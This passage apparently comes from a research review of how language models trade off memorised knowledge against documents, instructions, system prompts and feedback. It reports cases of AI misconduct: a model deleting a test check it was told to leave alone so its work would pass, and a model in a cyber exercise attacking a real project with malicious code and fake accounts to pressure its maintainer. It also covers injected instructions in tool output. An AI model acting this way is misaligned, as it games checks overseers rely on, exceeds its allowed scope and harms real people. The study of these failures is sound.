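| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

With the document alone, four of the five models followed it 94 to 100 percent of the time, whether the fact was obscure or well known. Llama 4 followed it 95 percent of the time for obscure facts and 72 percent for well-known ones. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it essentially every time.

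Once a model had given its own answer, the popularity of the subject mattered more. Claude followed the document 95 percent of the time for obscure facts and 72 percent of the time for well-known ones. The lower rates can't be attributed to memory alone, because the model's earlier answer was now in the context too. DeepSeek's low rate is also hard to interpret, since about a quarter of its responses in this condition matched neither source.

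Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many of these cases the document did not contradict a correct memorised answer. In another version of the test, the message containing the false sentence also included the model's earlier answer. Llama 4 then followed the document 83 percent of the time when its earlier answer had been wrong, but only 57 percent when it had been right. GPT-5.5 followed it 98 percent of the time in both cases.

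*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist a document more when the fact in question changes often, and that changeability predicts this resistance better than the fact's popularity does. If so, models resist documents most on the subjects where their memory is most likely to be out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect in a test that measured change by the number of Wikidata edits. But a film's director rarely changes, so on questions about directors the number of edits mostly reflects how actively people maintain the entry.

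Kortukov and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when given real documents, doing so in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases across six datasets. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference from earlier studies, because a wrong answer is more likely to be a guess than a firm memory. The models still made reading errors. On average, about a fifth of the answers from Llama 2 and Mixtral were new but wrong.

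Models kept their wrong answer more often when it also appeared in the document. One question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and the model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé. Kortukov and colleagues confirmed the effect by adding the wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama 2 7B then kept its answer 12.0 percent of the time, up from 0.4 percent.

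### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used the same conflicts in tasks that required different sources of knowledge. Contradictions made little difference when a model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. They lowered accuracy both when the model had to answer from the passage alone and when it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory.

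When GPT-5.2 had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with it, the largest such gap among six models. When it had to use only its memory, a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 percent, while an implausible one cut it only to 71.8 percent. A general preference for memory can't explain both results, because the model also relied on the passage when it should have used its memory.

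The newer GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's memory task, following the false document only 6 percent of the time. But the two tests differ in ways that probably matter. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and each document was a single sentence. Sun and colleagues took their plausible passages from datasets in which a question can have several defensible answers.

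Conflicts can also distort the scores on these tests when a language model does the scoring. In one example, a model accurately repeated a passage's dangerous advice about toothache, and GPT-4o marked the response wrong partly because the advice was harmful. On a set of 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human judges less often than the humans agreed with each other.

### Longer contexts

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, placed a relevant passage in increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Each question had one passage that agreed with the model's memory and another that contradicted it. The models did better with the agreeing passage, and the gap grew with the length of the context, reaching up to 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. With the contradicting passage, the models also gave the remembered answer more often as the context grew longer.

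Dilution of the model's attention fits this growth better than redundancy, which can't explain it because the irrelevant text gives no information about the passage's content. Failures to find the passage could also contribute, since the model can then answer only from memory.

The effect of added text varies between models. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between a false statement and the question. This raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B, an older open model, followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. In Qwen3 and Ministral 3, the same filler usually raised the rate little or lowered it, by as much as 28 percentage points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral 3. These texts are far shorter than the longest ones Yu Fu and colleagues used, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other, but they show that more text doesn't always favour memory.

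Making a model better at finding answers in its context can also make it worse at using what it remembers. Yu Fu and colleagues tested STRING, which changes how a model represents distances between tokens. STRING helped models find answers in long texts, but it made them take wrong answers from irrelevant texts when they could have answered correctly from memory.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models rely more on memory in tests with short false statements. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the correlation between size and the rate of remembered answers was 0.53. However, small models often haven't memorised the answer. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the dataset without help, so giving the name in the prompt didn't make them choose between the prompt and memory.

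The breakdown by subject suggests that missing knowledge explains part of the trend. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors and company founders, which small models rarely knew. It was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters mostly knew. Size therefore still matters when most models know the facts, but it matters less.

The wording of a question can matter more than the size of the model. In one Qwen3 model, rephrasing the question alone shifted the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, so comparing a small model in one study with a large model in another is risky. Differences in wording may also help explain why Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test, while the small tuned models of Pandere and colleagues rejected most of theirs.

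Recent models don't generally ignore documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on professional questions about health, economics and psychology. It kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time, then added a document that supported a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini and the two open models did. Because the documents were wrong, the models that relied more on memory gave more correct answers.

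None of these studies varies the number of useful conflicts in the training data, so they can't show whether larger models neglect documents because their training contains fewer such conflicts.

### Failure to use a document and justified distrust

A model that rejects a document may have failed to use it, or may have weighed it correctly and found it unconvincing. Suppose a model's memory is right 90 percent of the time on some kind of question, and a source is right 80 percent of the time, independently. When they disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favour of memory are

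0.9 × 0.2 : 0.1 × 0.8

or about 2.3 to 1, so the model should usually keep its answer. If the source is right 98 percent of the time, the odds become more than 5 to 1 in favour of the document. The same response can therefore be sensible with one source and a mistake with the other. Most conflict tests don't tell the model how reliable the source is, so the count of winning answers can't show which of the two has happened.

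If a model is explicitly told to report what a document states, giving a remembered answer instead is an error even if the document is false. Comparing its answers under this instruction with its answers to an open question can show whether it is unable to use the document or prefers its memory. All five of Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document when told to use nothing else, so their resistance in other conditions doesn't come from an inability to read it. A wrong answer on the hidden-sentence test is also an error, because the model has no good reason to distrust the sentence it has to find.

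The experiments on short claims and full passages vary how convincing a document looks but not how likely it is to be right, so they can't show whether a model's distrust is justified. To test this, researchers could give a model true and false documents of matched length and style, from sources with stated error rates. A well-calibrated model would follow the more reliable sources more often, and would abandon uncertain memories more readily than firm ones.

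Luo and colleagues distinguish between noticing a conflict and choosing which answer to give. Only about a third of the responses in their multiple-choice test mentioned the conflict. Models that mentioned it kept their correct answer more often, but Gemini and the Qwen model sometimes pointed out the conflict and still adopted the false answer. An explanation that omits the conflict doesn't prove that the model missed it, because Gemini and the open models mentioned it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the explanations they gave to users.

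Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a test in which they could calculate the right amount of distrust. They trained small models from scratch on millions of puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times in five, but some chests have changed so that only a hammer works. If a fraction ν of the chests have changed, the probability that a given chest is one of them after the key has failed k times is

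ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

For ν = 0.05, this probability is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once it passes about 44 percent, so a player should try the key twice and then switch. Before further training, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, both within one percentage point of the calculated values.

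The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for finishing the puzzle. This lowered the probability of switching after one failure to 10 percent and raised it after two failures to 77 percent, both changes towards the better choice. But when the original games showed the switch in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs did learn it when given four to eight times as much training.

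The models that kept using the key therefore did so because they had seen too few successful switches to learn from, not because they had good reason to distrust the evidence. A model trained on documents that almost always agree with its memory could have the same problem, although these experiments used tiny models, and the evidence was repeated failures rather than written claims.

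## Tests of instructions against habit and text already written

Habits from pretraining can outweigh an instruction, just as a memorised fact can outweigh a document. A model asked to give a famous phrase an unusual ending may write the usual one. Text already in the context can also outweigh an instruction. If the context contains twenty records in one format, a model may write another in that format even though the user has just asked for a table.

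### Famous phrases and typing errors

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Three of its 11 winning tasks give the model an instruction that conflicts with a habit. In Memo Trap, the model must end a famous quotation with a different last word. In Resisting Correction, it must copy a sentence containing a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". In Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and the model must give its first digit. In each task, the model's answer is whichever of two options it gives the higher probability, so chance accuracy is 50 percent.

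In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the tasks on model families whose training compute spanned a factor of about 100,000. On Memo Trap, most families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. When asked to copy text with typing errors, small models usually kept the errors, while larger ones corrected them more often. Performance on this copying task declined more steeply with size in two families fine-tuned using human ratings, although that training should have made them better at following instructions.

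McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. Redundancy can explain part of this. In ordinary text, an instruction almost never changes the last word of a famous quotation, so pretraining does little to teach a model to use the instruction when predicting that word. A small model that doesn't know the quotation hasn't learned an ending that conflicts with the instruction.

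In the copying-task prompt that McKenzie and colleagues print, two worked examples come before the test sentence, and both repeat an error-free sentence. The examples fit "copy the input" and "write the input correctly" equally well, so only the instruction "Repeat the input" indicates that the model should keep the error in the test sentence.

The trend had already begun to reverse in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks, including Redefine, and adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four. On six others, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy fell and then recovered, though the largest model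 often did no better than the smallest.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) ran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, and all three models got better at copying text with its mistakes intact. Memo Trap was a partial exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. These results concern reasoning length, so they don't show whether habits still get stronger with model size.

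Memorised text still causes errors in newer tests. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models well-known riddles and altered versions with different answers, and measured how closely each model could recite each original. An increase of one standard deviation in this recitation score multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered one. A model that would otherwise solve half of the altered riddles would then solve about 43 percent.

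### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models were better at overriding their habit of relying on the usual meaning of labels. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class with the labels swapped, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The researchers left the correct answers for the test questions unchanged, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50 percent, and a model that relied on the labels' usual meaning would score above it.

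When every label in the examples was swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it mostly followed the examples. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, and smaller models generally changed their answers little. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small open models still had trouble following swapped labels, and their answers matched them about half the time. That paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible.

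The two sets of results seem to conflict, since size made the habit harder to overcome in one and easier in the other. The amount of evidence in the prompt may account for much of the difference. For example, if a model favours the usual ending of a quotation by 1,000 to 1 and an instruction shifts the odds by a factor of 20, the model still favours the usual ending by 50 to 1. But if each swapped label shifts the odds by only a factor of 2, and the examples count as independent evidence, 32 of them shift the odds by a factor of more than four billion. A larger model may have a stronger habit and also learn more from each example, so the outcome depends on how many examples it gets. This would also explain why a single solved example helped PaLM.

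Instruction tuning made PaLM models worse at following swapped labels. When all labels were swapped, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31 percent, but the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. Tuning did make the models better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", and the smallest version gained 9.6 percentage points.

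A likely reason is that labels in the tuning data keep their normal meanings, so a model can often answer from the label names without learning anything from the examples. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) removed this shortcut by training models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols. The models recovered the ability to follow swapped labels, although they had not been trained on any. As in the robot experiments of Xing and colleagues, making an input necessary during training led models to use it.

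### System prompts over a conversation

A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places before a conversation, such as "Always reply in French". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long chatbots keep following it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. At every round they replaced one copy's message with a test question, and a program scored how well the other copy's answer followed its own system prompt. The benchmark has 100 system prompts, covering language, answer format, character, facts to remember and multiple-choice answers.

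In a test of 200 conversations, Llama 2 Chat 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the conversations went on, and GPT-3.5 also drifted within eight rounds. Llama also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could infer only from the partner's messages. The researchers conclude that the partner's instruction did not cause the drift, based on a further run in which the partner had no system prompt.

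Redundancy cannot explain this drift, because if the earlier replies already reveal the system prompt, the model can rely less on the prompt and still comply. When compliance falls, either the conversation has not preserved the instruction or something in it works against the instruction. For example, a partner who writes in English fills about half of the conversation with English, even when the system prompt asks for another language.

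Kenneth Li and colleagues suspect that the chatbot follows its system prompt less over a conversation because its attention to the prompt declines. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the added text were simply diluting attention, the share would fall steadily with every token, regardless of who wrote it. The researchers propose that the model's own words stay close to the directions already present in its internal states, while a partner's words can add new ones. They note that the attention data show only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together.

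### Patterns in long contexts

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) tests whether models can abandon a pattern that fills their context. In one set of 140 conversations, a pattern builds up over roughly 20,000 tokens before an instruction to change it. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, followed the new instruction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

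| Requested change | Original model | Ordinary DPO | Liao's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON records to a Markdown table | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| 500-word essays to a single word | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Shakespearean English to modern slang | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Normal prose to prose without the letter "e" | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A country's capital to its currency | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Step-by-step reasoning to the answer alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
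| One set of symbol meanings to another | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 66.4 | 67.9 | 74.3 |

The original model made four of the seven changes nearly every time, so a long pattern did not always override a new instruction. Most of its failures involved format, length and avoiding the letter "e". The failures with "e" may have little to do with the earlier text, because much stronger models also slip when asked to avoid the letter in a short prompt. Each category had about 20 conversations, so a difference of five percentage points is about one conversation.

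Liao's remedy has two parts. In training, it modifies DPO to give recent turns more weight, using pairs in which the preferred response fits the latest state of the conversation and the rejected one fits an earlier state. It also lowers the model's attention scores for older turns. In the simpler version, a token from d turns ago has its score reduced by

0.5 · d / 8

so a token from eight turns ago gets about 61 percent of the attention weight it would otherwise have, relative to the current turn. The system prompt is exempt, which keeps the developer's standing instructions from fading along with the old conversation.

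The largest improvement came in a test where a variable received the same value about 100 times in a 16,000-token context and then a new value once, near the end. The original model gave the new value in 27 percent of 100 trials, compared with 78 percent after the remedy. Redundancy cannot explain the original failures, because nothing else in the context reveals the new value. Dilution is more plausible, since the new value appears only once and the old one about 100 times. Pretraining may also encourage the error, because a statement repeated many times in a text is usually still true at the end.

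The remedy had mixed results on programming. Liao built 200 conversations of about 8,000 tokens in which the user first develops code under one requirement and then changes it. The eight kinds of change include switching to another library, inverting a condition, fixing a security flaw and replacing calls to a real service with simulated ones. On average, the original model kept the old approach in 41.5 percent of cases, compared with 37.4 percent after the remedy. The rate fell from 40 to 15 percent for simulated services but rose from 12 to 33 percent for security fixes. Lowering attention to old code may help when the model has to discard that code and hurt when it has to edit only a small part of it. The remedy also lowered the model's score on a general test of conversation from 6.99 to 6.67, about as much as ordinary DPO did.

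### Safety training and the first tokens

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 token by token, and found that standard safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of a response.

Similarly, more than half of the information in the one-bit instruction to write a formal or informal letter went into the first word. Whether to decline a request is also roughly a one-bit choice, and the opening words usually reveal it. Suppose a base model begins with a refusal 1 percent of the time, and training raises this to 99 percent. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 6.5 bits. Suppose also that, once a refusal has begun, the base model continues it 95 percent of the time and the trained model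 99.5 percent. The divergence at that point is only 0.05 bits, because the base model already predicts how refusals continue and training has little left to change.

The comparison holds only for responses that the trained model would normally write. In the letter example, the instruction became most useful when the text had departed from it, and the same should be true of a learned preference for declining. A small effect late in a refusal is therefore harmless, because the earlier text already leads the model to keep declining. If the effect is also small late in an unsafe response, the model has not learned what to do there. Ordinary training gives it few chances to learn this if nearly all the refusals in its examples begin with the first word.

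*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this second case by averaging the effect of training on each token over 200 rejected responses, which the model learns to avoid. Standard DPO had a mean effect of 3.3 at positions 20 to 100. Introducing the training examples in stages raised this to 9.0, averaged over three models, and strengthened the effect at almost every position. The concentration in early tokens therefore depends on the training method and is not a fixed property of autoregressive models.

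### Wrong priority and ignoring

Developers usually want the system message to take precedence over the user's message when the two conflict. Suppose the system message asks for JSON and the user asks for plain prose. If the model writes prose, it may have ignored the system message, or it may have taken account of both and put the user first. Removing the user's request for prose shows which happened. The model will now write JSON if it had put the user first, but will still write prose if it ignores the system message.

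Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that models follow a rule much less often when another instruction contradicts it. Their 1,200 prompts covered six pairs of conflicting rules, such as English versus French, or at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. Six models followed single rules 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the user's message contradicted the system message, they followed the system message 10 to 46 percent of the time on average.

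The models seldom mentioned the conflict, and mentioning it did not ensure the right choice. Llama 70B pointed it out in about a fifth of its responses. In those responses, it followed the system message 31 percent of the time, the user 38 percent, and neither in the rest.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, more cleanly separated which rules a model prioritizes from which it can follow. They chose 41 pairs of rules so easy that all eight of their models followed each rule alone at least 94 percent of the time. When the two rules conflicted, compliance with the one in the system message ranged from 10 to 96 percent. They also placed both rules in the user's message, to test whether being in the system message made a rule more likely to be followed. Llama 3.1 8B followed a rule 29 points less often when it was in the system message.

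A probe of Llama's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted which side would win with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the rules, their wording and their positions reached 80 percent. The probe could succeed without the model representing authority, so the researchers also changed the internal state directly. Shifting it in one direction raised compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 percent on four of the conflicts. For list styles and greetings, compliance rose whichever option the system message requested. For JSON and verb tense, it rose for only one of the options, so the shift may have partly worked by favouring a particular kind of output.

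*The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a coding task in which a model disregarded an instruction it had read. Claude Sonnet 5 had to pass a test that no honest program could pass, and was told not to modify the tests. It left the test alone in all six runs without notes from earlier tasks, and cheated in all six runs with them. In one of the runs with notes, it cited ten earlier cases of the same pattern, called the instruction boilerplate and deleted the contradictory check. The notes had led it to treat the instruction as uninformative. This is a single selected task, so it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

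### Whether capability makes instructions more binding

Recent models follow the ranking far more often than the models Geng and colleagues tested, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system message in 84.6 percent of conflicts with the user and passed 96.6 percent of comparable tests without a conflict. GPT-5.4 followed the system message in 98.3 percent of conflicts.

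Size alone doesn't produce this. Qwen 3 235B, one of the larger open models, scored only 60.4 percent. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, Llama 70B did slightly better than Llama 8B, but GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a clearer trend in one family, Gemma 4. Placing a rule in the system message made almost no difference to compliance in the smallest version but raised it by 19 and 45 points in the two larger ones. It also had almost no effect in Gemma 3 27B, probably because that model's chat format merges the system message into the user's, which leaves no separate signal of authority.

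McCauley and colleagues also placed instructions in text returned by a tool, such as a web page or an email, where the model should treat them as information rather than follow them. The average model handled these instructions correctly in 69.6 percent of cases, and Qwen 3 235B in 5.4 percent. Qwen's main problem was following text that had no authority, which is nearly the opposite of neglecting an input.

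Redundancy probably contributes to wrong priorities, with the redundant information being an instruction's source rather than its content. If system and user messages rarely conflict in training, a model can predict good responses without learning which of them ranks higher. Training on conflicts should then help. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried this in *IH-Challenge*, using rules that are easy to follow alone so that a failure would reflect priority rather than difficulty. Reinforcement learning on these conflicts raised GPT-5 Mini's score on a separate test of system against user messages from 0.84 to 0.95. The improvement did not extend to system messages against developer messages, an intermediate rank, where the score stayed at 0.86.

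Training can also teach models to rank instructions wrongly. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' responses, which developers often use to produce training rewards. On a set of examples where system and user instructions often conflicted, most judges scored well below chance because they tended to prefer responses that obeyed the user and broke the system's rule. A model trained on such judgements would be rewarded for putting the user first, however much information the system message carried.

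A model that gets better at prioritizing between two sources may still struggle with many. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), every model's accuracy on coding tasks fell as the number of ranks rose from six to twelve, although the number of rules the final answer had to satisfy stayed the same. The paper concludes that more reasoning alone is unlikely to solve this. Every rank was stated in the prompt and mattered to the answer, so redundancy is a poor explanation. The models more likely had trouble working out which rules applied.

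A more capable model therefore seems to have firmer habits, but also to understand instructions better and learn more from examples that contradict those habits. Whether it follows an instruction over a habit depends largely on whether its training included cases where the instruction called for a different response from the habitual one. The remaining failures of current models partly fit this account. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, the average model obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5 percent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 percent of the time. Models trained as agents get constant practice in calling tools, and probably little in using none when tools are available.

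## Tests of feedback, stated reasoning and other oversight signals

People can also correct a model after a mistake, read its reasoning for signs of trouble, or use a second network to find out what the model knows or what its users want. These oversight signals help only if some output depends on them. For example, the model's next answer must depend on the correction, and a tool's description of a model's internal activity must depend on that activity. Such a tool is usually a strong language model with knowledge of its own.

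### Correcting a wrong answer

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models improve with nearly ideal feedback. A solver model attempted a question. If its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context.

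The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. On nine tasks, accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then stopped improving below the level a model would reach if it used all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percent below that level.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude never solved. It attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task. Human annotators agreed with 96 percent of its labels. But the 100 percent figure is for AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so it covers few failures. "Resistance" can also include cases where the model tried to follow the feedback and failed. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, no model exceeded 20 percent after ten rounds,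 which looks more like difficulty with the task than neglect of the feedback.

Multiple-choice questions give a clearer test, because a model that merely crossed out each rejected option would solve any four-option question by its fourth attempt. Instead, the models often kept returning to one or two options. On GPQA, a set of science questions that normally have four options, Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5 percent with full feedback, but only 85.9 percent when told only that its answer was wrong. It failed about one question in seven that elimination would have solved.

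Distrust of the feedback could justify some repetition of a rejected answer. Suppose a model gives its first answer a probability of 70 percent and three alternatives 10 percent each, and believes the feedback is right 80 percent of the time. After one rejection, the first answer is still at 37 percent and each alternative is at 21 percent, so repeating it is sensible. After a second, independent rejection, the figures are 13 and 29 percent, and the model should switch. Keeping the same answer for ten rounds would make sense only if the model believed the feedback repeated the same error every time.

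Jiang and colleagues also found no link between a solver's initial confidence and how much it improved after feedback, although they measured confidence roughly, by the average token probability of its first answer. Solvers were no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known subjects than on others. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't determine where feedback fails.

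### Retries and copied mistakes

A model can improve over several attempts without using the feedback, simply because it gets more chances. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, using 13 open models, each acting as both student and teacher. The table gives the average improvement in accuracy from the first to the tenth attempt, in percentage points.

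| Task | Retrying without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Retrying alone produced about half of the improvement that students made with their best teacher. The best teacher's advantage may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose each student's best teacher based on the results.

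The choice of student affected the improvement more than the choice of teacher did. GPT-OSS-120B did better than Gemma 4 31B on the first attempt at mathematics, programming and language puzzles, but Gemma usually gained more from feedback and finished ahead. The ability to use feedback therefore seems partly separate from the ability to solve problems.

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether 842 revised answers addressed each point of feedback. It found that 44 percent addressed all of the points, 34 percent some and 22 percent none. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-job adviser instructed to decline other topics, but it answered a user who asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant. After feedback that it should have declined, it repeated its argument in each revision and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits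 to painting commissions.

In programming tasks, 48 percent of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the code that had just failed, compared with 6 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code.

Feedback can also fail because it contains little useful information. On tasks requiring specialised knowledge, Yen and colleagues measured the share of requirements missed in a first answer that were met in the best later attempt. This share was 36.5 percent with independent retries, 36.8 percent with criticism from a model that didn't know the grading criteria, and 73.8 percent when the critic knew them. A model that ignores the uninformed criticism may therefore lose nothing.

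Good feedback helps. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed deliberately corrupted answers 95.6 percent of the time with feedback and 86.3 percent without it. For a small model, the figures were 77.9 and 42.7 percent. The small model gained more because it found fewer of the problems by itself.

But feedback can have the opposite effect on small models acting as agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely six such models were to repeat a failed tool call, such as a request to a program with a wrong argument. With the failed call and its error message in the context, the log-probability of the identical call rose by 17.4 nats on average. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the call word for word in 19 percent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect remained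 when a neutral message replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying the call from their context.

The same competition may explain why, in *In-Place Feedback* (2025), editing the model's earlier answer directly worked better than adding feedback in a later turn. Direct editing removes the wrong text that the model could copy. On logic puzzles, it still worked better when the feedback only marked which entries were wrong, without giving the right values.

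Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that models without feedback training tend to repeat their first answer. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems after feedback, which brought Gemini 2.5 Flash close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts helped much less, although it improved the first attempts of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, by as much as the feedback training did.

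The evidence on feedback therefore favours two of the three senses of ignoring. When small models copy their earlier text, that text outweighs the correction. The training results suggest that many models have also not fully learned to use corrections, probably because they have had little practice revising answers. Neither failure resembles an optimal collapse, since accurate feedback would improve the next answer.

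### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The model also had internet access, which it used to submit malicious code to the project and create fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

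Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as "personas" that were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically replaced by a summary short enough to fit in the context. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued the task from the edited summary with simulated tools. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

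With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. But developers would normally put such a rule in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might carry more authority.

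The clarifications changed the model's answers, so they were not redundant. The explicit ban prevented most of the attacks, so Mythos 5 could use the summary while acting. The third sense of ignoring therefore fits best: the model took account of the information but gave more weight to completing the task.

However, the attack rate can't show whether the clarifications had a small effect on behaviour or none. If they had lowered the probability of an attack from nearly 100 to 97 percent, there would still have been a 47 percent chance (0.97²⁵) that all 25 runs continued the attack. A more sensitive test would measure how much each clarification changes the probability of the next step in the attack.

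The second sense may also apply in part. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, the model learned to use evidence of harm when asked about it, but not when pursuing a goal. AISI doesn't have the training details needed to test this.

Distrust is less convincing as the main cause. A model in a simulated exercise has some reason to doubt that the people it meets are real, but with enough clarifications Mythos 5 accepted that this person was real. In a second experiment with 100 simulated exercises, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. When it didn't, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. If harm to real people had weighed heavily in its decisions, it should have cited that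 harm more often as a reason to stop.

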